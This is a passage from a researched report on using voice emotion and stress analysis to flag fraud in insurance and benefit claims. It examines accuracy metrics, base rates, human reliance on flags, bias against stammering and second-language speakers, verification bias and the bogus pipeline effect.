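Models score much higher on acted speech. In Bellver-Soler and colleagues' tests, the open model emotion2vec+ averaged 0.667 across 21 mostly acted collections and 0.235 on the podcast clips. Seventeen of the 21 were in its training data, which probably explains part of the gap. Actors also exaggerate, and a fixed script removes variation in wording that a model would otherwise have to ignore. Some of the older scores are hard to check. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites a finding that about 81% of papers using IEMOCAP, a popular set of acted conversations, gave results that others could not reproduce, mainly because the set has no standard division into training and test data.

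*Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in conditions closer to working ones, using one clip from each of 65 patients and relatives at a hospital in Shenzhen. Two of the models gave identical answers and got 40 of the 65 right. The table shows the different ways to report that result.

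| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of clips with the right label | 61.5% |
| For each emotion, share of clips correctly judged to have it or not, averaged over the six emotions | 87.2% |
| The same, with more weight on rare emotions | 92.5% |
| Share of clips with the right label, with more weight on clips of rare emotions | 24.6% |
| For comparison: calling every clip neutral | 58.5% right |

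The second figure is high because a calm clip counts as a separate success for each emotion, such as anger or fear, that the model does not detect in it. The fourth figure is possible only if the models got 37 neutral clips and three happy ones right and missed all 21 that were sad, frightened, angry or surprised. The sample is small and the raters agreed poorly (median kappa 0.230), so these results do not show that the models never recognise fear. But a buyer told that a model is "92% accurate" needs to know which of these calculations produced the figure.

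Language affects predictions of valence more than predictions of arousal. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) trained a model on about 100 hours of English podcasts and tested it on a matching collection of Taiwanese Mandarin. On their development data, its CCC was generally 0.05 to 0.1 lower than that of a model trained on Mandarin. It matched that model for arousal after ten more hours of training on Mandarin, and for valence after 20. Even the model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin reached a CCC of only 0.27 for valence, against 0.55 for arousal. An insurer with Mandarin-speaking customers could learn roughly how excited they sound, but little about whether they sound pleased or upset.

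Telephone lines remove part of the speech signal. MSP-Podcast contains clean audio at 16,000 samples a second, and its team rejected any clip in which the speech was less than 15 decibels above the noise. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) reports that a phone agent receives audio at 8,000 samples a second, which software then converts to 16,000. The converted audio has the format the model needs but contains nothing real above 4,000 Hz, where much of the hiss of an "s" lies. The study tested word recognition, which got worse on noisy calls, mainly because of the missing frequencies, and only slightly worse on quiet ones. Emotion scores may be affected differently, and an insurer can find out only by having people rate a sample of its own calls.

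### The StressWaves Test

The health insurer Cigna put the StressWaves Test on its website for anyone to use. The test asks a person to choose a question and talk for at least a minute. It analyses the sound and the words, then returns a score and a rating of low, moderate or high stress. Cigna offered it to help people manage stress, not to judge claims. It called the test "clinical-grade" and encouraged people to retake it.

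Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023), in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*, found no published evidence that the StressWaves Test worked, so they tested it. They recruited 60 adults at Arizona State University, with an average age of 26, who all used the same headset and computer in a quiet room. Each person took the test twice within ten minutes and filled in the Perceived Stress Scale, an established ten-question form, either before or after. Participants did not see their scores. The researchers had calculated beforehand that 55 people would be enough to distinguish good repeatability (0.75) from moderate repeatability (0.5).

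They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gets the same score twice and around 0 when one person's two scores are no more alike than two different people's scores. The result was −0.106. Given how widely the scores spread, one person's two results would typically differ by about 7 points on a 0-to-40 scale. The low, moderate and high ratings were no more repeatable, with a kappa of −0.176 between the two runs.

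Agreement with the questionnaire was also poor. The average of the two StressWaves scores correlated with the Perceived Stress Scale at 0.200, which was not statistically significant. With 60 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.06 and 0.43. Together, the two scores accounted for 6.9% of the variation in questionnaire results. The poor agreement between the two StressWaves scores also limits how closely the test can match any other measure of stress.

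The product should give consistent results even when people change topic, because it lets them choose the question and reports on their "day-to-day" pressure, which cannot have changed in ten minutes. The quiet room and good headset should also have made the results more consistent. Cigna could object that only one of the 60 people chose the same question twice, and a person may well sound more strained when talking about work than about a holiday. The study covers one version of one product, so judging a later version would take another study.

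Yawer and colleagues suggest that natural variation in speech limits every algorithm that infers a complex state such as stress, however much data it trains on. This is probably too strong. Doctors deal with variable blood pressure by taking several readings, and a tool could similarly reduce some of the variation in speech by averaging recordings of a person's voice over weeks, though an insurer with only one claims call couldn't do this.

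### From emotion to fraud risk

An insurer relies on four premises if it treats a caller as worth investigating because its software marked them as stressed.

1. *The software hears what people would hear.* This holds moderately well for arousal on clean podcasts (a CCC of about 0.6) and less well for named emotions.
2. *People hear what the caller feels.* El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested this on 273 recorded monologues, after each of which the speakers had rated their own feelings. A model trained on podcast listeners' ratings agreed with outside listeners about arousal at a CCC of 0.48. With the speakers themselves its CCC was 0.03. The software was not to blame, because the human listeners did no better: their own CCC with the speakers was −0.04.
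3. *The feeling comes from lying.* An emotion label does not identify the cause, which may be the burglary or 40 minutes on hold.
4. *Dishonest callers feel it more than honest ones do.* The gap would have to be wide, and an honest person who fears losing the claim may be just as tense.

Some evidence supports the second premise. In a set of acted conversations, the model's arousal estimates had a CCC of 0.53 with the ratings speakers gave themselves after watching the recordings. Those speakers were judging themselves much as a listener would, so the monologues are probably a better guide to a phone call. Valence was also easier to predict than arousal when a monologue mattered personally to the speaker. A language model used the transcripts to rate how significant each monologue was to its speaker, and on those it rated highest, the speech model's valence estimates reached a CCC of 0.8.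 A theft claim surely matters to the claimant, so software might well detect that she is upset, as anyone would expect of a person who has been robbed.

A rough calculation shows how weakly a voice-based arousal score would track lying. It generously assumes that lying raises felt arousal by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). With equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, the correlation between lying and arousal is then 0.24. If the voice score is related to lying only through arousal, its correlation with lying is 0.24 times its correlation with arousal. Using the CCC as a rough stand-in for the score's correlation with arousal gives 0.24 × 0.53 = 0.13 for the acted conversations, or an AUC of 0.57. For the monologues, the AUC is 0.50, which is chance.

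A direct test would compare emotion scores with whether speakers were honest. None of the emotion studies above did this, since they all checked their models against listeners' or speakers' judgments of emotion. LVA is the closest thing to a product that inferred lies from emotions, and it failed, but its emotion labels had no sound basis. Models trained on recorded lies provide better evidence. Pretrained speech networks contain a good deal of information about emotion, so if emotion separated liars from truth-tellers, this training should have taught the models to tell them apart. They were right only about 53% of the time on unfamiliar recordings. Most of the lies were low-stakes laboratory ones, however, so the question remains open for real claims.

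A researcher could do this test with little effort by first choosing which emotion label should count as a sign of lying, then running an emotion model on the Oklahoma jail recordings.

### When perceived emotion is the target

Many uses do not need these premises, because the buyer only wants to know how someone sounds. Bellver-Soler and colleagues list voice agents, call-centre analysis and content moderation as applications. If a voice agent detects that a caller sounds frustrated, it can pass the call to a person, and the caller may well be grateful even if she was only tired. A model for this purpose can also express uncertainty by predicting how listeners' votes would divide. Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained theirs to do this, and on the podcast clips its probabilities were much closer to the real votes than those of the audio-language models they had not trained on emotion.

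Imperfect models can be useful, as they were in building MSP-Podcast. Neutral speech makes up 46% of the set collected without emotion models, but only about 30% of the whole corpus. The models made many mistakes, but at least five people rated every clip afterwards, so the mistakes did little harm beyond wasting some of the raters' time.

Medical uses are harder to judge because a tool that drew a doctor's attention to a worried voice could help. Yeung and colleagues point out that busy clinicians miss distress and that unaddressed distress leads to complaints. But their results show that the models they tried are not ready for this use. A tool for monitoring depression would have to detect what the patient feels, so it would depend on the second premise.

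Even the simpler uses can work worse for some groups of speakers than others, and the law restricts some of these uses. But a call-centre supervisor can check a "frustrated" label by listening to the recording, whereas an investigator cannot check a fraud score that way.

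## From score to decision: thresholds, rarity of fraud and who is wrongly flagged

An investigator who cannot check a fraud score needs to know how often such scores are right. That depends on the software, the threshold at which it flags a caller, and what share of callers are lying.

The software scores each call and shows the operator a flag if the score passes the threshold. In the Oklahoma jail test, its average sensitivity was 15% and its average specificity was 91.5%. At those rates, if 500 of 10,000 claims were false, the software would flag 75 of the false claims and miss the other 425. It would also flag about 808 of the 9,500 honest claims, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

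Picking claims at random would be right one time in 20, so at these rates a flag carries a little information. The absence of a flag carries almost none, because 4.7% of the about 9,118 unflagged claims are false, compared with 5% of all claims. An insurer that pays claims quickly because the software did not flag them takes nearly the same risk as it would without the software.

### Moving the threshold

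The insurer can lower the threshold to catch more liars, but this also flags more honest callers. Assume again that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. A threshold that 8.5% of honest callers exceed is 1.37 standard deviations above their average score. Since 15% of liars exceed it, it is also 1.04 standard deviations above the liars' average. The two averages are therefore 0.34 standard deviations apart, wherever the insurer sets the threshold.

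| Threshold (standard deviations above the honest average) | False claims flagged, of 500 | Honest claims flagged, of 9,500 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 24 | 216 | 10% |
| 1.37 | 75 | 808 | 8.5% |
| 0 | 316 | 4,750 | 6.2% |
| −0.95 | 450 | 7,864 | 5.4% |

To catch nine liars in ten, the insurer would have to flag 83% of its honest customers. With a strict threshold, it would flag few honest customers but miss nearly every liar. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many honest customers it is worth troubling to catch one more false claim. A seller who fixes the threshold in advance makes that decision for the insurer.

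### When fraud is rare

The chance that a flag is right follows from a short formula, in which "odds" means the number of false claims for each honest one:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

With 500 false claims among 10,000, there are 19 honest callers for every liar. For a flag to be right half the time, the software would have to flag liars at 19 times the rate of honest callers. At the jail rates, it flags them at 1.8 times the rate (0.15 ÷ 0.085).

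Now suppose that both sensitivity and specificity were 97%, which would be an extraordinary achievement for a voice score.

| Claims that are false | Sensitivity and specificity | False claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | False claims that pass | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% and 91.5% | 75 | 808 | 425 | 8.5% |
| 5% | 97% and 97% | 485 | 285 | 15 | 63% |
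| 1% | 15% and 91.5% | 15 | 842 | 85 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 97% and 97% | 97 | 297 | 3 | 25% |

If only 1% of claims are false, three-quarters of the people flagged by this excellent software are honest.

The real rate of fraud varies widely between kinds of claim. For 2025–26, DWP puts fraud at 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people out of work or on low incomes. The figure is 1.4% for Personal Independence Payment, which is for people with long-term illness or disability, and rounds to zero for the State Pension. These are shares of money, not of claims, and they include cases in which DWP has only "a suspicion of fraudulent intent". If the shares of claims matched the shares of money, the 97% software would be right in about 70% of its Universal Credit flags and 31% of its Personal Independence Payment flags. A trial on one benefit therefore cannot show how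 far to trust a flag on another.

An insurer could make flags more reliable by scoring only claims that already look suspicious. If 30% of those claims are false, a flag at the jail rates is right 43% of the time. But 28% of the unflagged claims are also false, which is too many to approve unchecked, so the insurer would have to investigate them all anyway. Most of the benefit would come from selecting the suspicious claims, before any voice analysis.

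### Ten questions, ten chances of a false alarm

The 8.5% from the jail is the average chance that a single truthful answer is flagged, and a scripted call contains many answers. If a caller gives ten truthful answers and each independently carries that chance, the probability that none is flagged is 0.915^10, or 0.41. About 59% of honest callers, or 5,600 of the 9,500, would then be flagged at least once.

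A caller who lies in one of the ten answers has a 62% chance of setting off at least one flag. That is close to the chance for a caller who tells the truth throughout, because nine of the liar's answers are also true and any of them can raise a false alarm.

Insurers can require more than one flag before they act. *Worries over Voice Risk Analysis to combat crime*, on the website of the British stammering charity Stamma, reprints a 2006 article by an insurance broker who stammers. By the broker's account, software typically scores 10 to 15 key questions on a claims call, and two negative scores usually put the claim in the high-risk category. With ten independent answers at the jail rates, that rule would flag 21% of honest callers and 23% of callers who lied once. With 15 answers, it would flag 37% of honest callers.

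One person's answers are unlikely to be independent, though, because a hoarse voice or a bad line affects all of them. If the dependence were complete, the same 8.5% of honest callers would set off a flag on every answer, and the other honest callers would never set one off.

The truth probably lies in between. Suppose one honest caller in five has a 30% chance of a false alarm on each answer and the rest have a 3.1% chance, which keeps the average at 8.5%. Then 41% of honest callers set off at least one flag, down from 59%. The two-flag rule still catches 20% of honest callers overall, but it catches 85% of the susceptible fifth and only 4% of everyone else. When some callers are more prone to false alarms than others, fewer honest callers are flagged at all, but repeated flags fall mostly on a minority who are likely to have the same trouble on their next claim.

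LVA's shifting baseline may partly offset this by spreading false alarms to callers who had given it nothing to react to.

### What people do with a flag

Insurers and councils say that a person makes the decision. How much this helps depends on how well people judge honesty, and the average listener recognises 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If an operator reviewed the 883 flagged claims at those rates, without being influenced by the flag, she would clear 493 honest claimants and 40 liars. She would still suspect 315 honest claimants and 35 liars, so one in ten of the people she suspected would be lying, compared with one in twelve of those flagged.

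An operator who has just seen a flag is also unlikely to judge the caller independently. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025), volunteers watched 20 clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television game in which two contestants each secretly chose to split a prize or steal it. Nearly all contestants promised to split, but 46% stole. The volunteers estimated the chance that the contestant in each clip would steal. Some volunteers saw flags on four clips from an algorithm that had analysed faces, words, voices, ages and prizes. The flags marked two contestants as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely.

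Without flags, volunteers thought the contestants in the first group only 6 percentage points more likely to steal than those in the second (44% against 37%). The gap was 16 points when the flag came after the clip and 38 points when it came before. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. The flags were right three times in four, so volunteers who saw them first became more accurate. But the researchers did not tell the volunteers how accurate the flags were, so much less accurate flags might have swayed them just as strongly.

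In the British councils' calls, the beep sounded while the officer was still listening to the answer, so its timing was closer to a flag before the clip than to one after it.

In other experiments, people resist an algorithm's accusations. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 986 people each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half were lies and that the writer was guaranteed a bonus only if not accused. A model trained on the statements was right 67% of the time. It recognised 81% of the lies but also labelled 47% of the truthful statements as lies.

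| What the judge saw | Share who accused the writer of lying |
|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% |
| A verdict the judge had not asked for | 30% |
| An unrequested verdict of "lie" | 40% |
| A verdict of "lie" that the judge had paid 5p to see | 85% |

When judges were offered the algorithm's verdict, only about a third asked for it. Those who did ask did not seem unusually suspicious, since judges who asked for a verdict but did not receive one were not reliably more likely to accuse than those who never asked. Their behaviour changed when they received a verdict they had chosen to rely on. In a claims department, most call handlers resemble the judges who received verdicts without asking, because their employer chose the software. The manager who bought it and the investigator who looks up a score before a visit are more like the judges who asked and paid for a verdict.

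People also overrule algorithms that are more accurate than they are. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020), people could adjust or overrule a text model that was right 69% of the time, and accuracy fell to chance. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to insurance. Its 373 participants read accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, some by people who might have been exaggerating to get more from an insurer. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from an invented AI system, which participants knew to be 54% or 89% accurate.

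Participants moved "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards the truthful end of a 100-point scale, but moved "truth" verdicts only 5 points the other way. The more confident the accusation, the further they moved from it. Part of that pattern could be an artefact, because anyone who leaves the slider near the middle ends up furthest from the most extreme verdicts. The difference between accusations and acquittals is harder to explain that way and suggests a real reluctance to call someone a liar. People's adjustments lowered the 89% system's AUC from 0.90 to 0.76. With the 54% system, the AUC was 0.57 after adjustment, which was not reliably better than the system's own 0.54.

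This reluctance would protect some honest claimants from an unreliable voice score, but it depends partly on knowing that the score is unreliable. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people read transcripts of a game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. After guessing which one was genuine, participants could switch to an AI's guess. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People relied on the 20% AI and did worse than they had on their own, unless they learned its accuracy. The 40% AI, a little better than chance, is the closest match to voice software, and it did not improve people's results whether or not they knew its accuracy.

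None of this research tested claims staff using voice scores, and a participant who reads one statement for a 50p bonus is in a different position from an operator who sees flags all day. But the results suggest that a poor flag does most harm when it comes before the person has formed a view, when the person wanted it, and when nobody has told them how often it is wrong.

The usual next step is closer questioning. This can work well if it turns up something that somebody can check, such as a date or a bank account. Otherwise it yields only a second impression of the same voice. An honest woman whom the council asks again about her savings has good reason to sound more tense the second time, and an officer who expects a lie may take the tension as confirmation.

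### Whose voices set it off

The broker worried most about hesitation. According to the article, the software typically marks a caller down for hesitating or saying "um", so someone who stammers on more than two key questions could end up looking like a criminal. The article gives no figures and describes the software as deciding without human involvement, which was not true of the councils' system. The mechanism is still plausible, because pauses and "ums" are among the better cues to low-stakes lies, and a model that learned those cues properly would probably mistake a stammer for lying.

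Calibration may make this worse. The broker says that many people who stammer plan a call in advance, including the introduction. If the software takes its baseline from that rehearsed opening, it records them at their most fluent, and their unplanned answers will differ from the baseline more than another caller's would.

A human check may not correct the error. *StutterStigma-TR*, a November 2026 paper on prejudice against people who stutter, notes that listeners may take stuttered speech as evidence of nervousness, weakness or incompetence. The officers in the British pilots considered stalling and nervous laughter alongside the software's beep. When the software and the officer both react to the same stuttering block, the officer's reaction adds no independent evidence.

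People speaking a second language face a similar difficulty. Composing a sentence takes them more mental effort, which is the best explanation for the few vocal cues that liars do show. The usual calibration questions cover their name and address, which they have probably said more often than anything else in the new language, while a question about a partner's occupational pension may need words they have never used. The direct evidence comes from related technologies. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites work showing that commercial speech recognition transcribes second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews, and that test takers' first languages affect automated scores in spoken English tests. According to the survey, the problem is hard to remove because accent, emotion and identity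 are mixed together in the same sound, whereas an engineer can delete a revealing word from a text.

Illness also changes the voice. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database*, recorded Chinese patients with dysarthria, a weakness or poor control of the speech muscles. Automatic emotion recognition was right 78% of the time for people without the condition and 60% for the patients. This does not establish how often a fraud score would be wrong about such patients, but a product that relies on emotion labels would have less accurate labels for them.

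The evidence on gender is less clear. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Emo-bias* that emotion models did slightly better on women's voices than men's, mainly because emotions were distributed differently between men and women in the training recordings. This advantage could disappear on the telephone because, according to research in the 2026 survey, phone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. *Affect Models Have Weak Generalizability to Atypical Speech* (2025) describes an earlier audit in which most models treated accents, languages and genders fairly evenly, and another that found gender bias, which was smallest in models that used only text.

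There are no comparable measurements for anxiety and grief, but both can shift a caller's pitch, so software that reacts to any departure from the baseline could flag anxious or grieving callers. People who claim on a life policy are often bereaved, and those who claim Personal Independence Payment are by definition ill or disabled. That benefit also has a low fraud rate, so few of its claimants are lying, though many have unusual voices.

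An overall accuracy figure can hide all of this. Suppose that 100 of the 9,500 honest claimants stammer and the software flags 85 of them, instead of the eight or nine it would flag at the average rate. The false alarm rate for the whole group rises by only 0.8 percentage points, so a buyer would notice the problem only by testing callers who stammer separately.

### Is a flag only an extra check?

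Insurers can reasonably argue that a flag does little harm, because they have to choose some claims to check and they still pay the claimant if the check finds nothing. If every check succeeded, then at the jail rates checking the 883 flagged claims would expose 75 false ones, compared with 44 from checking 883 claims at random.

This argument leaves out the burden on claimants. If a check costs the insurer £50, finding each false claim costs about £590, which may be well worth it on a large claim. That figure excludes the time the 808 honest claimants spend finding documents and waiting for a decision. A fortnight's delay is annoying for someone replacing a stolen camera but may be serious for a tenant whose rent depends on the payment.

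Some honest people will also withdraw their claims rather than answer more questions. If one in ten of those 808 did so, 81 people would go without money they were owed, more than the number of false claims the software had flagged. The real proportion may be much lower, but an insurer cannot know unless it asks people why they withdrew.

The check itself may be biased. In the broker's account, a high-risk result led the insurer to look at the claimant's credit rating, court judgments for debt, mortgage arrears and criminal record, and then to send a representative who already suspected theft. None of those records shows whether a burglary took place. A customer with old debts who is investigated because of a stammer will therefore look more suspicious afterwards than a richer customer with the same stammer. The National Institute of Justice mentions reports of false confessions in police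 investigations that used voice stress analysis. An insurance interview puts much less pressure on people than a police interview, but it can still lead an honest claimant to accept less than the claim is worth.

An insurer could make its extra check less harmful by not telling the investigator the score, including an equal number of unflagged claims, and paying undisputed amounts while the check is under way. The investigator would then have to find the evidence in the claim itself.

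## Why a deployment can look successful without a valid score

Insurers and councils have reported savings from voice scoring, even though the software does little better than chance. They could report savings even if it flagged callers at random. Callers may be more honest because they believe the software can detect lies. The questions asked alongside the scoring may bring out the truth. Investigators may find fraud only among flagged callers because they look nowhere else. Insurers may also count every abandoned claim as a fraud prevented.

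### Callers who believe in the machine

The first is known as the bogus pipeline effect, after a laboratory trick. Questionnaires often miss people's real attitudes because people choose answers that make them look good. To get around this, Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, convinced participants that a device could measure the direction and strength of their feelings, then asked them to predict its reading. They assumed that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine". In their experiments, participants who believed in the device were more willing to express feelings that people usually hide, such as prejudice against Black or disabled people.

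Jones and Sigall retell an old story about a prince who told suspects that a donkey would bray when the guilty man pulled its tail, then sent them in one at a time to pull it. He had dusted the tail with black powder, and only the thief, who was afraid to touch it, came back with clean hands. The trick would have failed if the thief had known that a donkey can't detect guilt.

*20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found a reliable shift towards honest answers, which was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show. *Ethical Issues in the Use of the Bogus Pipeline* (Aguinis and Handelsman, 1997) reports an average shift of about 0.4 standard deviations.

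The effect depends heavily on how convincing the machine is. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley (1993), in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity...*, pooled 30 comparisons from studies of cigarette smoking and found an average effect of 0.05. It was 0.22 when researchers showed a video of the test detecting smokers and 0.01 when they only described the test. Live demonstrations had much larger effects, but only two comparisons used them, with 15 and 21 people seeing the demonstration. An insurer's recorded announcement only describes the test, so these results suggest it would change little. However, most of the smoking studies involved schoolchildren, and a policyholder who fears prosecution may take an announcement more seriously.

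Results for other behaviour are mixed. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* cites a meta-analysis that found no benefit for reports of drinking or marijuana use, and a randomised study in which pregnant women were nearly twice as likely to admit drinking under a bogus pipeline. In *Unraveling honest responding*, Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026) found only three papers from 2017 to 2021 that tested the method, and not all of them reported a benefit. The researchers consider it impractical outside a controlled laboratory.

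### Fourteen per cent against forty

The best evidence that voice analysis itself has this effect comes from the Oklahoma jail, where the software detected few lies. Damphousse and colleagues compared their 2006 interviews with a survey the same team ran there in 2003. In 2006 the interviewers told the men that a computer would detect deceptive answers. Of the 215 men who tested positive for at least one drug, 30 (14%) had denied any recent use, compared with 49 of 122 (40%) in the earlier survey.

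| Drug found in the urine | Users who denied it, 2003 | Users who denied it, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 40% | 14% |
| Marijuana | 33% | 11% |
| Cocaine | 52% | 46% |
| Methamphetamine | 62% | 40% |
| PCP | 100% | 56% |

Chance alone would almost never produce the gap in the first row, but nobody assigned the men to the two groups at random. The men arrested in 2006 may have differed from those arrested in 2003. The 2003 interviews also took 20 minutes instead of five, covered more subjects, and took place in a hallway with guards further away. Damphousse and colleagues argue that a longer interview should build rapport and so encourage honesty, but a tired man might also say "no" to get it over with. Men with something to hide may also have been more likely to refuse an interview once they heard about the computer.

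The men in both groups knew they would have to give a urine sample, so a fake lie detector seems to have made a large difference to people who already faced a real test. This is surprising enough to suggest that something else contributed. The gap for cocaine was small and could easily be chance, which also suggests that belief in the machine had less effect when the admission was more serious.

The interviewers suspected the effect before anyone analysed the data, and it is consistent with the randomised experiments, so the computer probably made some of the men more honest. Whether it cut lying by two-thirds is much less certain. The men also had little to lose by admitting drug use, whereas a policyholder who admits to a false claim loses the payout.

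### Better questions

A council or insurer that introduces voice scoring usually also changes how it questions people. Someone who used to send in a form may now have to answer a trained officer's questions, in a fixed order, about savings, a partner's income and recent changes. A claimant who overlooked a pension under "other income" on the form may remember it when an officer asks about pensions from old jobs. If the council compares its spending before and after the change, it will credit the voice software with this saving, although the claimant was not lying and the software may have detected nothing.

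Flags also lead to closer questioning. Suppose the software beeps at random and the officer rings back every caller it flags. Some will turn out to have given wrong answers, because a second conversation about any group of claims would find some. The beeps will seem right to the officer, who won't see the software's misses because nobody rings back the callers it passed.

### Finding fraud only where the software points

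Verification bias is the distortion that arises when only flagged cases are investigated. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are false, and its software flags 1,000 claims at random. On average, 50 of the flagged claims are false. Investigators examine all 1,000 and prove fraud in 30. The insurer pays the other 9,000 claims without checking them and treats every claim without proven fraud as honest.

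| | As the insurer counts it | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 30 | 500 |
| False claims flagged | 30 (100%) | 50 (10%) |
| Honest claims not flagged | 9,000 of 9,970 (90%) | 8,550 of 9,500 (90%) |

The insurer can truthfully report that the software flagged every fraud the insurer found. The random flag appears to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90%, which would be excellent.

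If the average claim is £1,500, the insurer has also saved £45,000 on the 30 claims where investigators proved fraud. The saving is real, but it came from the investigations, and investigating 1,000 claims chosen at random would have saved about as much. If the investigators had examined only 500 random claims the year before, they would have proved fraud in about 15, so the software would seem to have doubled the number of frauds detected.

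The same bias can affect a model that learns from its own results. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, note that insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest. They show that an insurer can update its model with the usual formula even though it chose which claims to examine. However, it may never examine the kinds of claims that would correct the model. In their simulations, always choosing the most suspicious claims could leave the model with the wrong weights, however many claims it learned from.

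They propose choosing claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim rated at 20% would be ten times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 2%, but the 2% claim would still sometimes be chosen. In the simulations, the model learned the correct weights with this method. The insurer would detect less fraud in the short term, because investigators would spend time on less suspicious claims. The evidence is theoretical and simulated, and it assumes that an investigation reveals whether a claim is fraudulent.

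### Counting abandoned claims as frauds

People abandon claims for many reasons, such as finding the missing item, learning that the excess is more than it was worth, or not wanting to do the paperwork. Suppose 3% of claimants did so before the insurer bought any software, which is 300 of the 10,000 claims. If the insurer now counts each abandoned claim as a fraud prevented, it will report a saving of £450,000, ten times the value of the proven frauds, even though the abandonment rate has not changed.

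Suppose also that 50 of the 950 honest people flagged by the random software drop their claims because of the extra questions. The reported saving rises by another £75,000, and it would rise further if more honest customers gave up.

A fair count would include only withdrawals above the rate among similar callers whose voices were not scored, and only the false claims among those. To estimate how many were false, the insurer would have to ask some of the people who withdrew why they did so, and promise that their answers would have no consequences. The estimate would be rough because some people who had made false claims would still lie.

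### A trial that would separate the causes

An insurer could find out what the voice score contributes by randomly assigning callers to groups as they ring. The three main groups would get a real score, a random score that raises flags equally often, or no score. All three would hear the same announcement that software may analyse their voice, and operators would ask them the same questions. Two smaller groups would help measure the effects of the announcement and the script. One would go through the same script without the announcement or a score, and the other would make claims in the old way.

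| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Real score against random score | Information in the voice score |
| Random score against no score | The effect of flags and the closer questioning they cause |
| Announcement without a score against neither | The bogus pipeline effect |
| Script without announcement or score against the old procedure | The effect of the questions |

In a test that mixes real flags with fake ones, the operators must not know which are real. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people who ask for an algorithm's verdict usually follow it, and an operator who trusted only the real flags would question those callers harder. The insurer should also count every caller who connects, including those who hang up, because a successful deterrent would lead some to hang up before making a claim.

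Investigators would then check a random sample of claims from every group, flagged and unflagged, without seeing the scores. If they checked one in 20 of the unflagged claims, each fraud they found there would represent an estimated 20. The insurer would need to decide in advance how to count savings and withdrawn claims. It would also need to record delays and refusals for honest claimants.

The trial would have to be large. At the jail rates, with 5% of claims false, the real score would flag 15% of the false claims, and a random score that flagged the same number of claims overall would flag 8.8% of the false ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 430 false claims in each of the two groups, or 8,600 callers per group if investigators checked every claim. A large insurer could manage this. An insurer interested only in accuracy could more cheaply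 score calls without showing anyone the scores and check a random sample of claims.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of voice scoring with all these parts. The jail study avoided verification bias by testing every man's urine, whatever the software indicated, but it did not have random flags or a randomised comparison group for the bogus pipeline effect. Suitable data are scarce in fraud research generally. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a method that depends on random audits, but had to simulate them because the public datasets contained no real ones, so it could not establish that the method saves money in practice.

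### Secrecy removes the deterrent

If an insurer scores calls without telling callers, the scoring cannot make them more honest, so the insurer loses the bogus pipeline effect and must rely on the accuracy of the score alone. Closer questioning would still find some fraud, but the insurer could question people chosen at random, or for reasons it could explain to them, without analysing anyone's voice.

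An insurer might also want secrecy to stop fraudsters from learning how to beat the software. This would be a good reason if the software worked, since a caller who knows that it counts pauses can rehearse, but the insurer would first need evidence that it does work. The insurer could also say in its advertising that it analyses voices, without mentioning this on each call. The advertising would still have some deterrent effect on people who had seen it, though probably less than telling each caller, and the scoring would no longer be secret.

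### Can a machine that does not work be a good deterrent?

The argument for falsely threatening callers with lie detection is that, if the threat stops false claims, honest policyholders pay lower premiums and the insurer needs fewer investigations. Honest callers would also seem to have little to fear from the warning.

Aguinis and Handelsman use a dialogue to present the equivalent argument about research. The defender says that more honest answers are valuable and that participants seldom seem upset when researchers explain the deception afterwards. The critic replies that the researchers are lying, that participants may feel forced to reveal private or illegal behaviour, and that the benefits go mostly to other people. Both agree that nobody should use the method where it has no demonstrated benefit.

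An insurer has a weaker defence for deceiving people than a researcher does. It does not explain the deception afterwards, because that would end the deterrent, and callers who need the money cannot easily refuse to take part. An insurer that sincerely believes its software works is not lying, but it loses that excuse once a fair test shows that the software does not work.

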